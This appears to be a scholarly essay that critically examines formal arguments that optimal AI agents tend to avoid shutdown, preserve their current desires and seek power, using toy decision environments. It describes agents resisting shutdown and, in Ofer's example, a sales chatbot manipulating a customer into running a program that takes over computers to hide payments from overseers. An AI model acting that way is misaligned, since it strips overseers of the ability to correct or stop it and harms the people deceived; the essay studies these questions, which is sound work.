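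A one-way street has the same feature. Suppose it has four parking spaces in a row and ends in a scrapyard that no car leaves. At each space the driver can park for good or drive on. With uniform rewards and a very patient driver, the first space has a POWER of 5/6 and the second a POWER of 4/5, since five final stops are reachable from the first and four from the second. Staying at the first space preserves more options, but four fifths of goals favor driving on because their best stop is farther down the street.

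Theorem 6.13 can't be used to show that most goals favor staying, because the stops beyond the first space are also reachable from it, so the branches overlap. The theorem does apply to where the driver ends up. The first four stops together contain a copy of the scrapyard, and four fifths of goals favor one of those stops. Most drivers therefore avoid the scrapyard, even though most of those who reach each of the first three spaces drive on toward it.

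The detour in the previous section, where going north leads to more POWER but most goals favor going northeast, also involves overlapping branches. Turner and colleagues explain the mismatch by comparing POWER to a mean and the chance of being optimal to a median. A few goals that gain a lot from going north can raise its POWER, but each still counts as only one goal in determining which action is usually best.

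Results about single choices also don't combine automatically. Shimi's essay considers an agent that faces two choices in a row. At the first, it can stop at one ending or go on toward three others. At the second, it can stop at one of those three or go on to the last two. Going on is right for 3/4 of goals at the first choice and for 2/3 of the remaining goals at the second, so it is right both times for only 1/2 of all goals. If stopping at either choice leads to the same "off" state, there are only three endings. An agent that wants to be off loses nothing by waiting until the second choice to stop, so going on at the first choice is compatible with every goal, and going on both times is right for 2/3 of them.

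The gap grows with the number of choices. Suppose an agent passes ten exits, each leading to a different ending, before it reaches a final room with two more endings. At each exit, most of the goals that favored passing every earlier exit also favor passing this one. But only 2 of the 12 endings are in the final room, so one sixth of goals favor going all the way.

Comparisons of POWER have a similar problem. In the earlier environment, L1 has at least as much POWER as the terminal state for most goals, and R1 has at least as much as L1 for most goals, but Turner and colleagues warn that these may not be the same goals. If a goal rewards only one state, L1 has strictly more POWER than the terminal state when the rewarded state is L1 or L2, and R1 has strictly more than L1 when it is R1 or R2. No such goal makes POWER strictly increase from the terminal state to L1 and from L1 to R1.

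Chance causes a different difficulty, because swapping states moves probabilities between them without changing the probabilities' values. Ofer gives the example of an action that causes immediate death with probability 0.7515746, when that exact number appears nowhere after the other action. The first action's outcomes then have no copy among the second's, however many options the second leaves open. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that irregular randomness can make the requirement hard to meet, and leave "almost similar" sets of outcomes to future work.

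The conclusion can still be true in such a case. Suppose one button turns the agent off with probability 0.7515746 and otherwise leaves it painting fences forever, while another button gives it a free choice among three other endings. The gamble is never better than the better of its two results, so it can be the best choice only if "off" or painting ranks first among the five endings, as in two fifths of the rankings. With uniform rewards, the gamble is best for about 20 percent of goals. The symmetry conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary. Where they fail, most goals may favor more options, as with these buttons, or fewer, as on the one-way street, so one has to examine the environment directly.

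A reply to Ofer in the same discussion proposes a more general defense. If rewards are uniform, a small change in the environment's probabilities should only slightly change how likely an action is to be optimal, so the theorems should almost hold in environments that almost have the right symmetry. This is plausible, but the reply describes it as a quick sketch. The argument also assumes uniform rewards, and a result can hold for uniform rewards but fail in some orbits. In the bare fork at γ = 0.5, 58 percent of goals favor the open door if all five rewards are uniform, but only 50 of the 120 arrangements of the uneven rewards do.

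The theorems are also more informative about survival than about resources. When its conditions hold, Corollary 6.14 implies that most goals favor avoiding a terminal state. Turner and colleagues prove no matching theorem for accumulating resources. Extrapolating from their results, they conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources when γ is close to 1.

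## Environments in which the incentive disappears

If unequal options give most goals a reason to avoid shutdown, that reason should weaken as the options become more equal, and reverse when the side that includes shutdown has more options. One can test this by changing the environment and, in one case, how far ahead the agent looks.

### Worlds where the agent can always go back

In a "communicating" environment, the agent can get from any state to any other with certainty, though perhaps slowly. The best long-run average reward is then the same from every state, because the agent can always travel to the states that serve its goal best and stay among them, and a finite journey doesn't change an average over an endless future. An agent that cares only about this average loses nothing by any single step, including a step into "off".

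In the fork, the incentive to avoid "off" altogether disappears if every door works in both directions, because a robot that wants to play chess can be off for a while and then play chess forever. Corollary 6.14 still applies, so most goals still favor spending the long run somewhere other than "off".

An agent that discounts does lose something by going the wrong way, and Turner and colleagues prove a limit on the difference in POWER. Their Proposition 5.5 concerns two neighboring states, s and s′, where the agent can move from either one to the other in a single step with certainty. If all rewards lie between b and c, then

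|POWER(s, γ) − POWER(s′, γ)| ≤ (c − b)(1 − γ).

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the two states differ in POWER by at most 0.01.

To prove this, suppose s has the higher POWER. An agent in s′ can first step to s, earning at least b, and then act as it would have from s. POWER is an average reward per step in which the next step has weight 1 − γ and all later steps together have weight γ, so the POWER of s′ is at least (1 − γ)b + γ·POWER(s). The gap is then at most (1 − γ)(POWER(s) − b). Since POWER(s) can't exceed c, this is at most (1 − γ)(c − b).

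The same argument works for states that are n steps apart, with 1 − γⁿ in place of 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99 and with rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is about 0.1 for ten steps and 0.63 for a hundred, which rules out little. So whether a step is reversible in practice depends on how long it takes to undo relative to how far ahead the agent looks. If a machine stays off for a thousand steps before someone restarts it, an agent with γ = 0.99 values what follows at less than a ten-thousandth of its undelayed value, so for that agent the shutdown is practically permanent.

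In the two-way fork, suppose a goal gives reward 1 for chess and 0 for everything else. The agent reaches chess in two steps if it goes straight there, and in four if it first enters "off" and comes back. The delay multiplies the value of its future by γ², a loss of about 2 percent at γ = 0.99 and of three quarters at γ = 0.5. In the original fork, the agent loses all of that value if it enters "off", because it cannot come back.

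However, the share of goals that favor the open door hardly depends on whether the doors work both ways. In the earlier example with three endings and γ = 0.99, it stays at about 74 percent, because under most goals the best ending is on that side and the agent has no reason to go elsewhere first. Making the world reversible reduces how much the agent would sacrifice under each of those goals to avoid "off". The chess-playing robot would accept a 1 percent loss, but not a 3 percent loss, to keep someone from pushing it through the wrong door.

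### Trees that branch evenly

In a regular tree, the agent can never go back, but every state has the same number of new branches, and branches never rejoin. Suppose an agent writes three messages, each either A or B, and the state is the transcript so far. There are eight possible complete transcripts, and each message, whether A or B, halves the number the agent can still produce, from eight to four to two to one.

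Every message permanently closes off options, but in every orbit, exactly as many goals favor opening with A as with B, at every discount factor. Swapping each transcript that begins with A for the one that begins with B and continues the same way turns every policy that starts with A into one that starts with B, with the same timing. Each branch therefore contains an exact copy of the other, so Proposition 6.9 applies in both directions, which gives the equality. An incentive of this kind requires one choice to close off more than another.

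If the tree never ends and every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, all states have the same POWER. Ofer raised this as a difficulty for the theory in an online exchange with Turner. The example was a chatbot that works as a salesperson. If the state includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window, nothing the customer does can narrow the tree. Turner agreed that POWER is then constant but saw no problem, since most goals in that environment don't favor any particular text.

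They disagreed about a more realistic version, in which the state includes the location of every atom in a world like ours. To set aside failures of the agent's own computer, Ofer assumed that the agent's text appears somewhere in that world at every step, whatever else happens. Ofer argued that if the goal is to maximize the customer's payments, the best message might manipulate the customer into starting a program that takes over computers, so that nobody at the bank can notice the payments and stop them. The usual reasons for seeking control seem to apply, even though the possible texts still form a regular tree.

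Turner replied that this describes one goal, and a convergent incentive has to hold for most goals. Nothing that happens in Ofer's world expands or limits what the agent can write later, so the environment is equivalent to one in which the agent fills numbered slots with text, and no text is better than the rest for most goals. More generally, Turner argued that a world can be complicated and full of people without having the structure that produces convergence. But Turner also said that if people can switch the agent off or interfere with it, the tree is no longer regular and POWER changes. Ofer agreed that where an agent can lose its influence, states in which it keeps that influence generally have more POWER.

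In the example with eight transcripts, if the operator closes the chat after an opening A, only one transcript starts with A, compared with four that start with B. This is the fork with k = 4, so four fifths of the rankings favor B. Real chatbots run on computers that people can switch off, so they fit this version better than the regular tree.

In Ofer's version the chat never closes. Suppose the customer walks away after A, so further text changes nothing, while B gives the agent control of the customer's bank account, and each of the four continuations after B has a different result. Goals that rank all eight transcripts still split evenly between A and B. But if goals concern only what happens to the customer, there are five results to rank, one after A and four after B, and four fifths of the rankings favor B. Turner's claim therefore holds for goals defined over every detail of the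 state, but Ofer is right that a salesperson's goals are unlikely to be of that kind.

Ofer proposed weighting goals by how likely people are to encounter a system that pursues them, with more weight on simple goals. Turner agreed that POWER can be calculated with such weights. He expected the structured goals that people give machines to show convergence in practice, but was less sure that favoring simple goals would be enough to produce it. The regular tree is therefore a poor model of a chatbot acting on real people, unless the chatbot's goals concern the text itself and nobody can interrupt it.

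### Agents that care only about the next step

An agent with γ = 0 chooses whichever next state has the highest reward. Turner and colleagues point out that if rewards are independent and identically distributed, such an agent is as likely to go left as right in their example environment, although going right leaves more options. At the fork, the agent compares only the reward for "off" with the reward for the room, so half the goals favor each, however many endings the room leads to.

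Even as γ approaches 0, the room still has more POWER than "off", because POWER measures how well the agent can do after it arrives. But an agent that looks only one step ahead ignores what it could do after arriving when it chooses a door, so unequal options alone are not enough to create the incentive.

Most goals can still lead a one-step agent to avoid shutdown if the unequal options are one step away. If four doors lead to four different rooms and a fifth leads to "off", the agent will choose a room under four fifths of goals. A little foresight can also change the agent's choice when the next states have equal reward. If only chess has any reward, an agent with γ = 0 has no preference between the two doors of the fork, but an agent with γ = 0.01 takes the open one.

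Short-sightedness also gives no protection if the rewards reflect the future. Turner and colleagues prove that for any goal and any discount factor between 0 and 1, one can construct another goal that has the same optimal policies at any other discount factor in that range. They do this by building each state's long-run value into its reward. Similarly, a chess program that looks only one move ahead, but scores each position by the chance of winning from it, will protect its queen without considering the later moves in which it will need the queen. The even split at the fork depends on counting all assignments of rewards equally, and designers who want a useful short-sighted agent have a reason to choose atypical rewards.

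### Worlds where the one-way door leads to more

Suppose a traveler can live in either of two towns on the mainland or take a one-way ferry to an island with eight villages. The traveler is patient, only these ten places carry rewards, and all rankings of them are equally likely. The favorite place is on the island in eight rankings out of ten, so most goals favor taking the ferry, even though the traveler can't return.

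If the ferry keeps running, all ten places stay reachable from the mainland, so most goals favor moving to the island even though it has less POWER, as on the one-way street. If today's ferry is the last, anyone who stays can reach only the two towns. With uniform rewards, the mainland's POWER is then 2/3, compared with 8/9 for the island. The same 80 percent of goals favor leaving, but leaving now leads to the state with more POWER.

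More generally, if one door leads to j permanent endings and the other to k different ones, the share of rankings that favor the second door is

k/(j + k).

The original fork has j = 1, and the share falls below one half when j is larger than k. If a machine can either run forever at one workbench or shut down and choose among nine other jobs after a restart, 90 percent of the rankings favor shutting down. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* gives a constructed example called Dreamland, in which a large network of harmless states replaces the single shutdown state and most goals favor going there. Permanence alone therefore can't explain the incentive, since most goals favor a permanent step when it leads to more of the endings.

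### Whether the incentive arises only where options are unequal

Whether the incentive disappears when two separate branches offer equal options depends on what "equal" means. If each branch contains an exact copy of the other, including the timing and the probabilities, then by Proposition 6.9 no orbit has a majority of goals that favor either one. But if the branches only have the same number of options, a majority can still favor one of them.

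Delay can create an incentive to avoid shutdown even when each choice leads to only one outcome. Suppose one door leads to chess in one step, while the other leads to a waiting room with no reward and then to shutdown. If the rewards for chess and shutdown are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, 75 percent of goals favor chess at a discount factor of γ = 0.5, because shutdown takes one step longer to reach. At γ = 0.99, only 50.5 percent do.

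Chance can have a similar effect, even when the agent is patient. Suppose one door leads to "off" for certain, and behind the other a fair coin decides between chess and painting. Each door again offers one option. Among goals satisfied by exactly one of the three endings, two thirds favor the coin, because the ending that satisfies them is chess or painting. But if two of the three endings satisfy each goal, two thirds of the goals favor "off" instead. Neither door contains a copy of the other, so the theorems don't determine which one most goals favor, and the answer depends on how many endings satisfy each goal.

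Tarsney shows that this problem is general, because no notion of power that counts as a convergent goal can rank every pair of options an agent might face unless one knows something substantive about what the agent wants. When it can't rank a pair, it makes little sense to ask whether the two options are equal. Tarsney also objects that the existing theorems make substantial assumptions about the agent's situation, so they give limited support to a thesis about a wide range of situations. The regular tree and the island support this objection, since in both of these simple environments an agent with a typical goal has no special reason to keep its options open.

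## Gallow's test: random desires in one-off and sequential decisions

Gallow tests the thesis on arbitrary decisions rather than in an environment chosen to suit it. He imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are unknown and treats those desires as a random draw. The reader can specify any set of available acts, what each might bring about, and with what probability. Gallow then works out whether rationality alone makes the agent more likely to choose some acts than others. An act is convergent in his weak sense if an agent with n available acts has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it, even if that chance is small.

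Like Thorstad, Gallow separates what would be useful to an agent from what it would pursue. He writes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but that he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people have suggested to him that acquiring wealth and technology would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligence. He replies that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so this suggestion assumes something about its desires. The reply is weaker for downsides such as delay, since a faster agent loses less time, whatever it wants to use that time for.

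### How Gallow draws the desires

In Gallow's model, a "world" is a way everything could turn out, and a desire function assigns each world a number for how well it satisfies the agent. He assumes that every world has the same expected value, that a world's value is as likely to be a given distance above this average as below it, and that the values of different worlds are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict another. He bases these assumptions on Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", the claim that an intelligent agent could have any desires at all. The independence assumption is unrealistic, because an agent that likes one world will usually like others that differ from it only in some detail.

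Gallow also distinguishes small-world decisions, in which at least one world could result from either of two different acts, from grand-world decisions, in which different acts never lead to the same world. For example, suppose a robot can bring coffee by the stairs or the elevator. The decision is small-world if the worlds record only whether the coffee arrives, but grand-world if they also record the route.

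Whether a decision is small-world or grand-world affects which acts can be best. Suppose an agent can choose chess, painting or theorem-proving for certain, or let a lottery decide among them. In a small-world decision, the lottery is worth an average of the three, so it can't beat the best of them. In a grand-world decision, "chess by lottery" and "chess by choice" are different worlds, so an agent that enjoys surprises may prefer the lottery to everything else. Gallow proves that in any grand-world decision, each act is the single best one under infinitely many desire functions.

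Gallow argues that real decisions are grand-world. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π may have to decide whether to pause and put humanity's atoms to other uses, and we shouldn't rule out that it would prefer to keep calculating.

### One-off decisions

Gallow's central result (Proposition 3) is that, for any two acts with different expected consequences, random desires are as likely to favor the first as the second. His proof is technical, but the result also follows from a shorter argument. Every desire function has a mirror image, in which worlds that were above average are equally far below it, and vice versa. The mirror image reverses every preference between acts, and Gallow's assumptions make a desire function and its mirror image equally likely. This argument applies to both small and grand worlds.

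No act has more than a 50 percent chance of being the single best one, because it must be better than every alternative and has only a 50 percent chance of being better than any particular one.

The result depends on the assumption that values above and below average are equally likely. In the earlier choice between "off" and a coin flip, Gallow's random desires split evenly, but two thirds of the goals satisfied by exactly one ending favor the coin. Under these goals, most endings are worse than average. Tarsney calls agents with such goals "hard to please" and contrasts them with "easy to please" agents, which find most outcomes nearly ideal and mainly want protection from the few bad ones. Gallow's assumption rules out a tendency toward either type.

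With three or more acts, a bias can appear even though every pair is tied. To show this, Gallow assumes that the values of all worlds come from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. The agent's expected utility for an act A then has standard deviation σ‖P_A‖, where

‖P_A‖ = √(sum of the squared probabilities of the worlds that A might bring about).

This number is 1 for an act whose result is certain, about 0.71 for a fair coin flip between two worlds, and 0.5 for an even lottery over four. Averaging over many worlds pulls an act's expected utility toward the middle, so an act that leaves less to chance is more often the best available, and also more often the worst.

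Gallow illustrates the size of the effect with three acts that have 38, 33 and 29 percent chances of being chosen. In a grand-world decision, these are the chances of choosing a certain result, a coin flip between two worlds and an even lottery over four, respectively.

In a grand-world decision among n acts, each act also has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which is 25 percent for three acts and 12.5 percent for four. An act that spreads its probability over a vast number of worlds has close to this minimum chance. Its expected utility is almost always near the average, so it is best only when all n − 1 other acts fall below average, and each does so half the time.

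Gallow sees no general connection between this bias and the goals on Bostrom's list. An agent that improves its own cognition can't foresee what it will choose afterward, so the improvement may leave more to chance. The future may also be less predictable if a highly novel and disruptive agent survives than if it is destroyed.

### Decisions in several steps

Gallow distinguishes two ways an agent can make a series of choices. A resolute agent picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want to do at each later step and chooses its current step based on those predictions.

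He separates the two with a puzzle. An agent wants only paperclips, and a perfect predictor has already given it 100 of them if it foresaw that the agent would hand one back at the second stage, and none otherwise. At the first stage, the agent can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. Suppose the agent treats its own acts as evidence of what the predictor foresaw. The sophisticated agent knows that once it learns the prediction it will see no point in handing one back, so it expects to end up with nothing if it learns it. It therefore gives up the 90, later hands one back, and ends up with 9. The resolute agent keeps the 90, learns the prediction, hands one back anyway, and ends up with 99.

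Resolute and sophisticated agents both favor first steps that allow more choices later. In Gallow's "Take or Wait?" game, an agent can take each day's prize or wait for the next, and taking a prize ends the game. Suppose there are ten prizes, and an agent that waits until the last day has to take the last one. Nine of the ten possible plans begin with waiting. Each plan has a certain outcome, so with normally distributed desires each is best with probability 1/10, and a resolute agent waits on the first day with probability 9/10. A sophisticated agent compares the first prize with the best of the other nine, so it also waits with probability 9/10. This is the fork with k = 9, for which the k/(k + 1) count gives the same result.

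Without the normal distribution, his weaker assumptions imply only that the first prize is best with a probability between 1/512 and 1/2, so the agent waits with a probability between 1/2 and 511/512.

Gallow finds a similar bias toward keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent will choose between a and b, but can first change its desires so that it will certainly choose a. If it keeps its desires, it gets the better of two possible worlds, and if it changes them, it gets a third possible world. If the values of the three worlds are identically distributed, keeping its desires is better with probability 2/3, as at the fork with k = 2.

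Gallow denies that a bias toward more choices is a bias toward survival, because an option can allow for more choices without guaranteeing them. In his example, an agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Suppose the game allows at most nine rounds and the agent is equally likely to adopt any of the ten possible plans. It then plays the first round with probability 9/10 and dies during the game with probability about 1/2.

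The example separates survival from choice by giving the safe option only one future. Suppose instead that the safe option leads to a free choice among ten pastimes, and that a survivor of a single round of roulette gets the same choice. If goals concern only the pastimes and death, ten elevenths of them favor safety. Which version is more typical depends on the environment. Gallow doesn't try to settle this, because he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to decisions, though he does assign them to desires.

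### Plans that share a first step

In 2023 Gallow posted a draft of the paper to an online forum, where Jeremy Gillen objected that none of its models included an act like gathering resources or improving technology. Gillen proposed a model that did, a world described by a thousand numbers that an agent can edit over a million steps, and expected most random goals to favor gaining more control early on. In *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*, Gallow answered that he had meant to prove things about every model, not a particular one. He was not at all confident about what would happen in Gillen's world, but he stood by his proof that random desires are as likely to favor one complete plan as another. He saw one bias toward the step that increases control, because more plans begin with it, and an opposing bias against it, because those plans leave more to chance.

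Gillen then sharpened the objection by comparing two plans. One makes a million small edits, while the other first improves the agent's technology and then makes 999,999 larger edits. The two plans may well be equally likely to be best, as Proposition 3 implies, yet almost every goal's best plan could still begin with the improvement. Gillen therefore suggested asking whether a particular first act, out of n possible ones, has a better than 1/n chance of being chosen.

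This objection is right. In "Take or Wait?", every plan ties with every other, but nine out of ten start with the same step. Gallow counts first steps in that game, so the objection doesn't refute his treatment of sequential decisions. It does weaken his broader statement that one should not give better than even odds to choices that promote survival or resource acquisition, because a tie between complete plans can't support a claim about first steps. He concludes more carefully that, for most items on Bostrom's list, there are decisions in which an agent with random desires is no more likely to pursue them than not. That is true, but such agents could still have a strong bias toward survival in the decisions they actually face.

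Gillen's example needs its own assumption, that similar histories have similar values. Gillen set aside both of Gallow's biases by making the world deterministic and keeping the number of available edits the same with or without the better technology. If every history is instead a separate world with an independent value, the two first steps lead to equally many plans, and random desires split evenly between them, as they do between the opening messages in the regular tree. If similar histories do have similar values, larger edits are an advantage because they let the agent reach histories that differ more in value. Gillen acknowledged that the result depends somewhat on how one draws the desires.

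Tarsney compares whole sets of lotteries rather than individual plans. He argues for survival on the grounds that a dead agent can no longer affect anything, so it has only one lottery available, and a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing. That holds only in a small-world decision. If being idle and being dead are different worlds, the living agent's options no longer include the dead agent's lottery, and the argument has to rely on a relabeled copy of that lottery instead.

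### The fork with chance added

At the fork with three endings beyond the open door, if the agent can choose each ending with certainty, normally distributed desires give a 75 percent chance of choosing the open door, the same as counting rankings. The two methods give different results when the agent can only choose among lotteries. The figures below assume a patient agent and a separate set of worlds for each lottery.

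| Behind the "off" door | Each of the three choices beyond the open door | Chance that the open door is better |
|---|---|---|
| One certain world | One certain world | 75% |
| One certain world | A fair coin flip between two worlds | 70% |
| One certain world | An even lottery over four worlds | 65% |
| One certain world | An even lottery over 100 worlds | 53% |
| An even lottery over four worlds | One certain world | 83% |

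Adding more choices makes up for this only slowly. With 99 choices beyond the open door, the simple count gives 99 percent, but the figure is only about 60 percent if each choice is an even lottery over 100 separate worlds.

A risk at the door itself has a different effect. Suppose the open door jams half the time, and a jam switches the agent off. If this is the same "off" as behind the other door, the agent loses nothing by trying, and the figure stays at 75 percent. If being switched off by a jam is a separate outcome, which the agent may like more or less than ordinary "off", the figure falls to 64 percent.

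Under Gallow's assumptions, however, chance can never reverse the majority as long as the "off" door offers only one lottery. For "off" to be the better door, it has to beat every plan beyond the open door, and by Proposition 3 it beats any given plan only half the time. This argument doesn't require an exact copy of one door's options behind the other, so it also covers irregular gambles such as Ofer's, where the orbit vote gives no answer. It does assume that the agent is neither hard nor easy to please.

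The comparison also depends on how uncertain the world is after a shutdown, since events continue when the agent is off. If all four plans at the fork spread their probability equally widely over separate worlds, the figure returns to 75 percent. Uncertainty weakens the case for the open door only if staying on makes the future less predictable than shutting down does. Gallow suggests this might be true of a disruptive agent.

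## How the count changes when outcomes are divided differently

Three quarters of the rankings favor the open door at the fork because it leads to three endings and the other door leads to one. But treating "off" as one ending is a modeling decision. A machine can be off in different places and with different data on its disks, and a more detailed description would count these as separate outcomes. The main objection to counting outcomes is that changing the description in this way can shrink or reverse the majority, even though the world stays the same.

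### Splitting and merging endings

Suppose that after the robot goes through the "off" door, it can roll into any of five storage bays before it shuts down for good. One modeler lists a single ending, "off". Another lists five, one for each bay. If all rankings of the resulting eight endings are equally likely, each ending is the favorite in one eighth of them, so only three eighths of the rankings favor the open door. With k endings beyond the open door and m behind the "off" door, the share that favors the open door is

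k/(k + m).

The same formula applied to the ferry example, but there the two sides differed in how many places a traveler could live, whereas here both modelers are describing the same robot and doors.

Merging the endings beyond the open door also lowers the share. For example, a modeler who cares only whether the robot is running might combine chess, painting and theorem-proving into a single ending, "on".

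| Endings behind the "off" door | Endings beyond the open door | Share of rankings that favor the open door |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Chess, painting, theorem-proving | 3/4 |
| Off | On | 1/2 |
| Off in any of five bays | Chess, painting, theorem-proving | 3/8 |
| Off in any of five bays | On | 1/6 |

A modeler who chooses k and m freely can get any fraction between 0 and 1, even when the numbers are large. If a running agent can do a trillion different things, counting a trillion distinguishable ways of being off lowers the share to one half.

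But dividing both sides equally finely doesn't change the share. If the robot can also choose among five rooms for each of its three pastimes, there are 15 endings beyond the open door and five behind the other, so the share is again 3/4. The objection therefore works only if the description divides one side more finely than the other.

The theorems of Turner and colleagues hold under either description, but they give different answers about which door most goals favor. With a single "off" ending, the options beyond the open door contain a copy of what the "off" door offers. With five bays, the options behind the "off" door contain a copy of the three pastimes, so most goals of a patient agent favor going off. Corollary 6.14, the result about single resting places, also still holds. Any given bay is the best ending for only one eighth of the rankings, so most goals favor ending up elsewhere.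 But avoiding a particular bay is no longer the same as avoiding shutdown, and five eighths of the rankings put one of the bays first.

In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner discusses the objection using an environment where one action leads to a single permanent state and another leads toward three. Someone could object that the single state is a million states that look alike to us. If the agent can choose among all million as endings, the share of rankings that favor the other action falls from 3/4 to about three in a million. Turner accepts this consequence if goals can rank the copies differently. In Pac-Man, if reward functions could assign different rewards to an astronomical number of versions of the nearest "game over" screen, optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die immediately. But Turner denies that a modeler may divide states at will, because the way an agent receives its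 observations determines which states it has.

Splitting "off" into five bays lowers the share of goals that favor the open door only if the robot can choose its bay. In that case, the share falls from 75 percent to 37.5 percent. If the operators instead assign the bay at random, the value of the "off" door is the average reward of the five bays. With uniform rewards, that average exceeds the reward of the best of the three pastimes for only 15 percent of goals, so the open door's share rises to 85 percent.

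This limits how far a modeler can push the objection by adding very fine details. A robot may be able to choose its bay, but it can't choose the final position of every dust particle on its casing. Tarsney makes a related point that "absolute power", the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is arguably impossible if outcomes are divided finely enough.

### A blog that nobody reads

The modeler can also change the division by adding something to the state that affects nothing else. In a comment that Turner quotes in *MDPs are not subjective*, Ofer imagines a student who writes about every action in a blog that no one reads. The modeler may include the blog's text in the state or leave it out.

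Without the blog, a student who takes algebra and then history may end up in the same state as one who takes history and then algebra. With the blog, these are two states, because the posts appear in a different order. Different sequences of actions now always lead to different states, so the graph of states is a tree. If the student always has the same number of actions to choose from, the tree is regular, and Ofer concludes that every state has the same POWER when rewards are independent and identically distributed.

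Suppose the student chooses between two actions on each of ten days, after which nothing changes. An expelled student will end up in one job whatever they do, while an enrolled student can get any of four. If the states record only the job, rewards are uniform and the student is patient, expulsion has a POWER of 1/2 and enrollment a POWER of 4/5. If the states also record the blog, each student can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different records, and both positions have a POWER of 1,024/1,025, so expulsion no longer appears to reduce the student's options.

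In a tree that ends, POWER falls as the end approaches, because fewer records remain possible. States at the same distance from the end have equal POWER. An agent always chooses between such states, so no action has a general advantage over another.

The example works for expulsion because an expelled student can keep blogging, whereas death ends the blog. If one choice leads to immediate death and the other to ten more days of posts, the first allows one possible record and the second allows 1,024. Adding the blog then raises the share of goals that favor staying alive from 80 percent to 99.9 percent. Adding a record can remove an incentive to avoid shutdown only if the agent can keep changing that record after it is shut down. The same harmless addition to the state can therefore erase or enlarge an option asymmetry, depending on when the record stops growing.

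A student who cares only about jobs has the same best plan whether or not the modeler records the blog posts, but recording them changes which goals are counted. When every combination of job and blog text gets its own independent reward, almost all the goals are partly about blog texts. Splitting "off" into five bays likewise adds goals under which the robot strongly prefers one bay to another, and these goals produce the new majority.

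### Dreamland

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad argues that the dependence on counting poses a dilemma for Turner and colleagues. He takes their small environment, with L1 and L2 on the left and R1 and R2 on the right, and replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, the large network mentioned earlier. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two of its states in one step, but can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

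If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of both the options on the left and those on the right. Proposition 6.9 then implies that, at every discount factor, at least as many goals favor entering Dreamland as favor going left, and likewise for going right. Thorstad suggests that one could argue from this, as Turner and colleagues do about shutdown, that agents will tend to enter Dreamland and stay there.

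The effect is large for a patient agent. In the original environment, if all rankings of the states are equally likely, shutdown is the best choice for between a fifth and a quarter of goals, because it must outrank L1, R1 and R2, and is certain to be best if it also outranks L2. Suppose Dreamland has 96 states. With L1, L2, R1 and R2, there are then 100 states where the agent could spend time in the long run. The highest-ranked state is in Dreamland in 96 percent of rankings, so at least 96 percent of goals favor going there.

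Defenders of the counting argument can accept this prediction, but Thorstad argues that they then have not found a durable threat. In his earlier paper, he defines a durable threat as one that people can't easily fix, and holds that arguments for existential risk must identify such threats. If most agents would rather count sheep than do anything else, people could avoid the danger by teaching agents about Dreamland. He allows that a fixable threat might still help us see how other threats could arise, but says that showing this requires an argument that draws on the mathematics of the theorems.

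The other response is to reject the prediction. A sophisticated agent would not be drawn to Dreamland by its number of states, because those states are much alike and the agent would value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this response, but it gives up the style of argument used to infer shutdown avoidance from the structure of the environment. If an agent would treat 96 ways of counting sheep much as it would treat one shutdown state, the number of states in a region is weak evidence of whether the agent will go there, and a model's use of a single state for shutdown is weak evidence of whether the agent will avoid it.

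Accepting the prediction isn't as easy a remedy as Thorstad suggests, because it works only if agents' goals really are spread over Dreamland's states. A robot that wants to play chess has no reason to enter, no matter how many kinds of sheep-counting Dreamland contains. And a machine that leaves to count sheep does no work, so its developers would probably keep adjusting it until it stayed, and the agents they ended up using would have no interest in Dreamland.

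These doubts about the remedy are also reasons to reject the prediction, so they give a defender reason to take the other side of the dilemma. The defender can then reply that sheep-counting states may differ only in ways that hardly any goal is about, while chess, painting and theorem-proving differ in ways that many goals are about. If so, Dreamland can be treated as roughly one outcome and the pastimes as three, and the open door keeps its advantage.

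The five bays show how much this reply requires. Let q be the share of goals that are indifferent between the bays, and suppose that the remaining goals rank all eight endings, with every ranking equally likely. The open door is better for 3/4 of the indifferent goals and 3/8 of the others, so its overall share is

(3/8)(1 + q).

This exceeds one half when q is greater than 1/3. With a million bays, almost none of the other goals favor the open door, so q has to be greater than 2/3. Most goals can therefore still favor the open door even when "off" is divided this finely, provided that enough of them ignore the differences.

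That assumption is plausible for bays and sheep, but it concerns what agents want, and the theorems were attractive partly because they seemed to need few such assumptions. Thorstad is therefore right that rejecting the prediction weakens the counting argument, though a defender who can say which differences matter to agents, and why, may be able to rebuild it.

### The principle of indifference

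The difficulty resembles an old problem in probability theory. According to the principle of indifference, if we know of no reason to expect one possibility more than another, we should give them all the same probability. This works well for a shuffled deck of cards, but it can give inconsistent answers when there are several ways to list the possibilities.

In an argument that *Appendix A. Keynes finds an incongruity* quotes, the economist John Maynard Keynes illustrated this with density and specific volume, which is the volume of a unit of mass. Suppose we know only that a substance's specific volume is between 1 and 3. By the principle, it is as likely to be between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 3, so the probability that it is below 2 is 1/2. Density is 1 divided by specific volume, so it must be between 1/3 and 1, and a specific volume below 2 means a density above 1/2. The range from 1/2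 to 1 makes up three quarters of the range from 1/3 to 1. Applying the principle to density therefore gives the same outcome a probability of 3/4, even though density and specific volume are, as Keynes put it, "alternative methods of measuring the same objective quantity".

People rely on something like this principle when they draw conclusions about an unknown agent from a count of goals. Tarsney treats all outcomes alike when drawing random goals, explicitly to express ignorance about what an agent wants. Turner and colleagues write that without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favor seeking power when their conditions hold. In both cases, the equal treatment applies to whatever outcomes or states the model lists. A modeler who replaces "off" with five bays knows no more about the agent than before, but gets 3/8 instead of 3/4.

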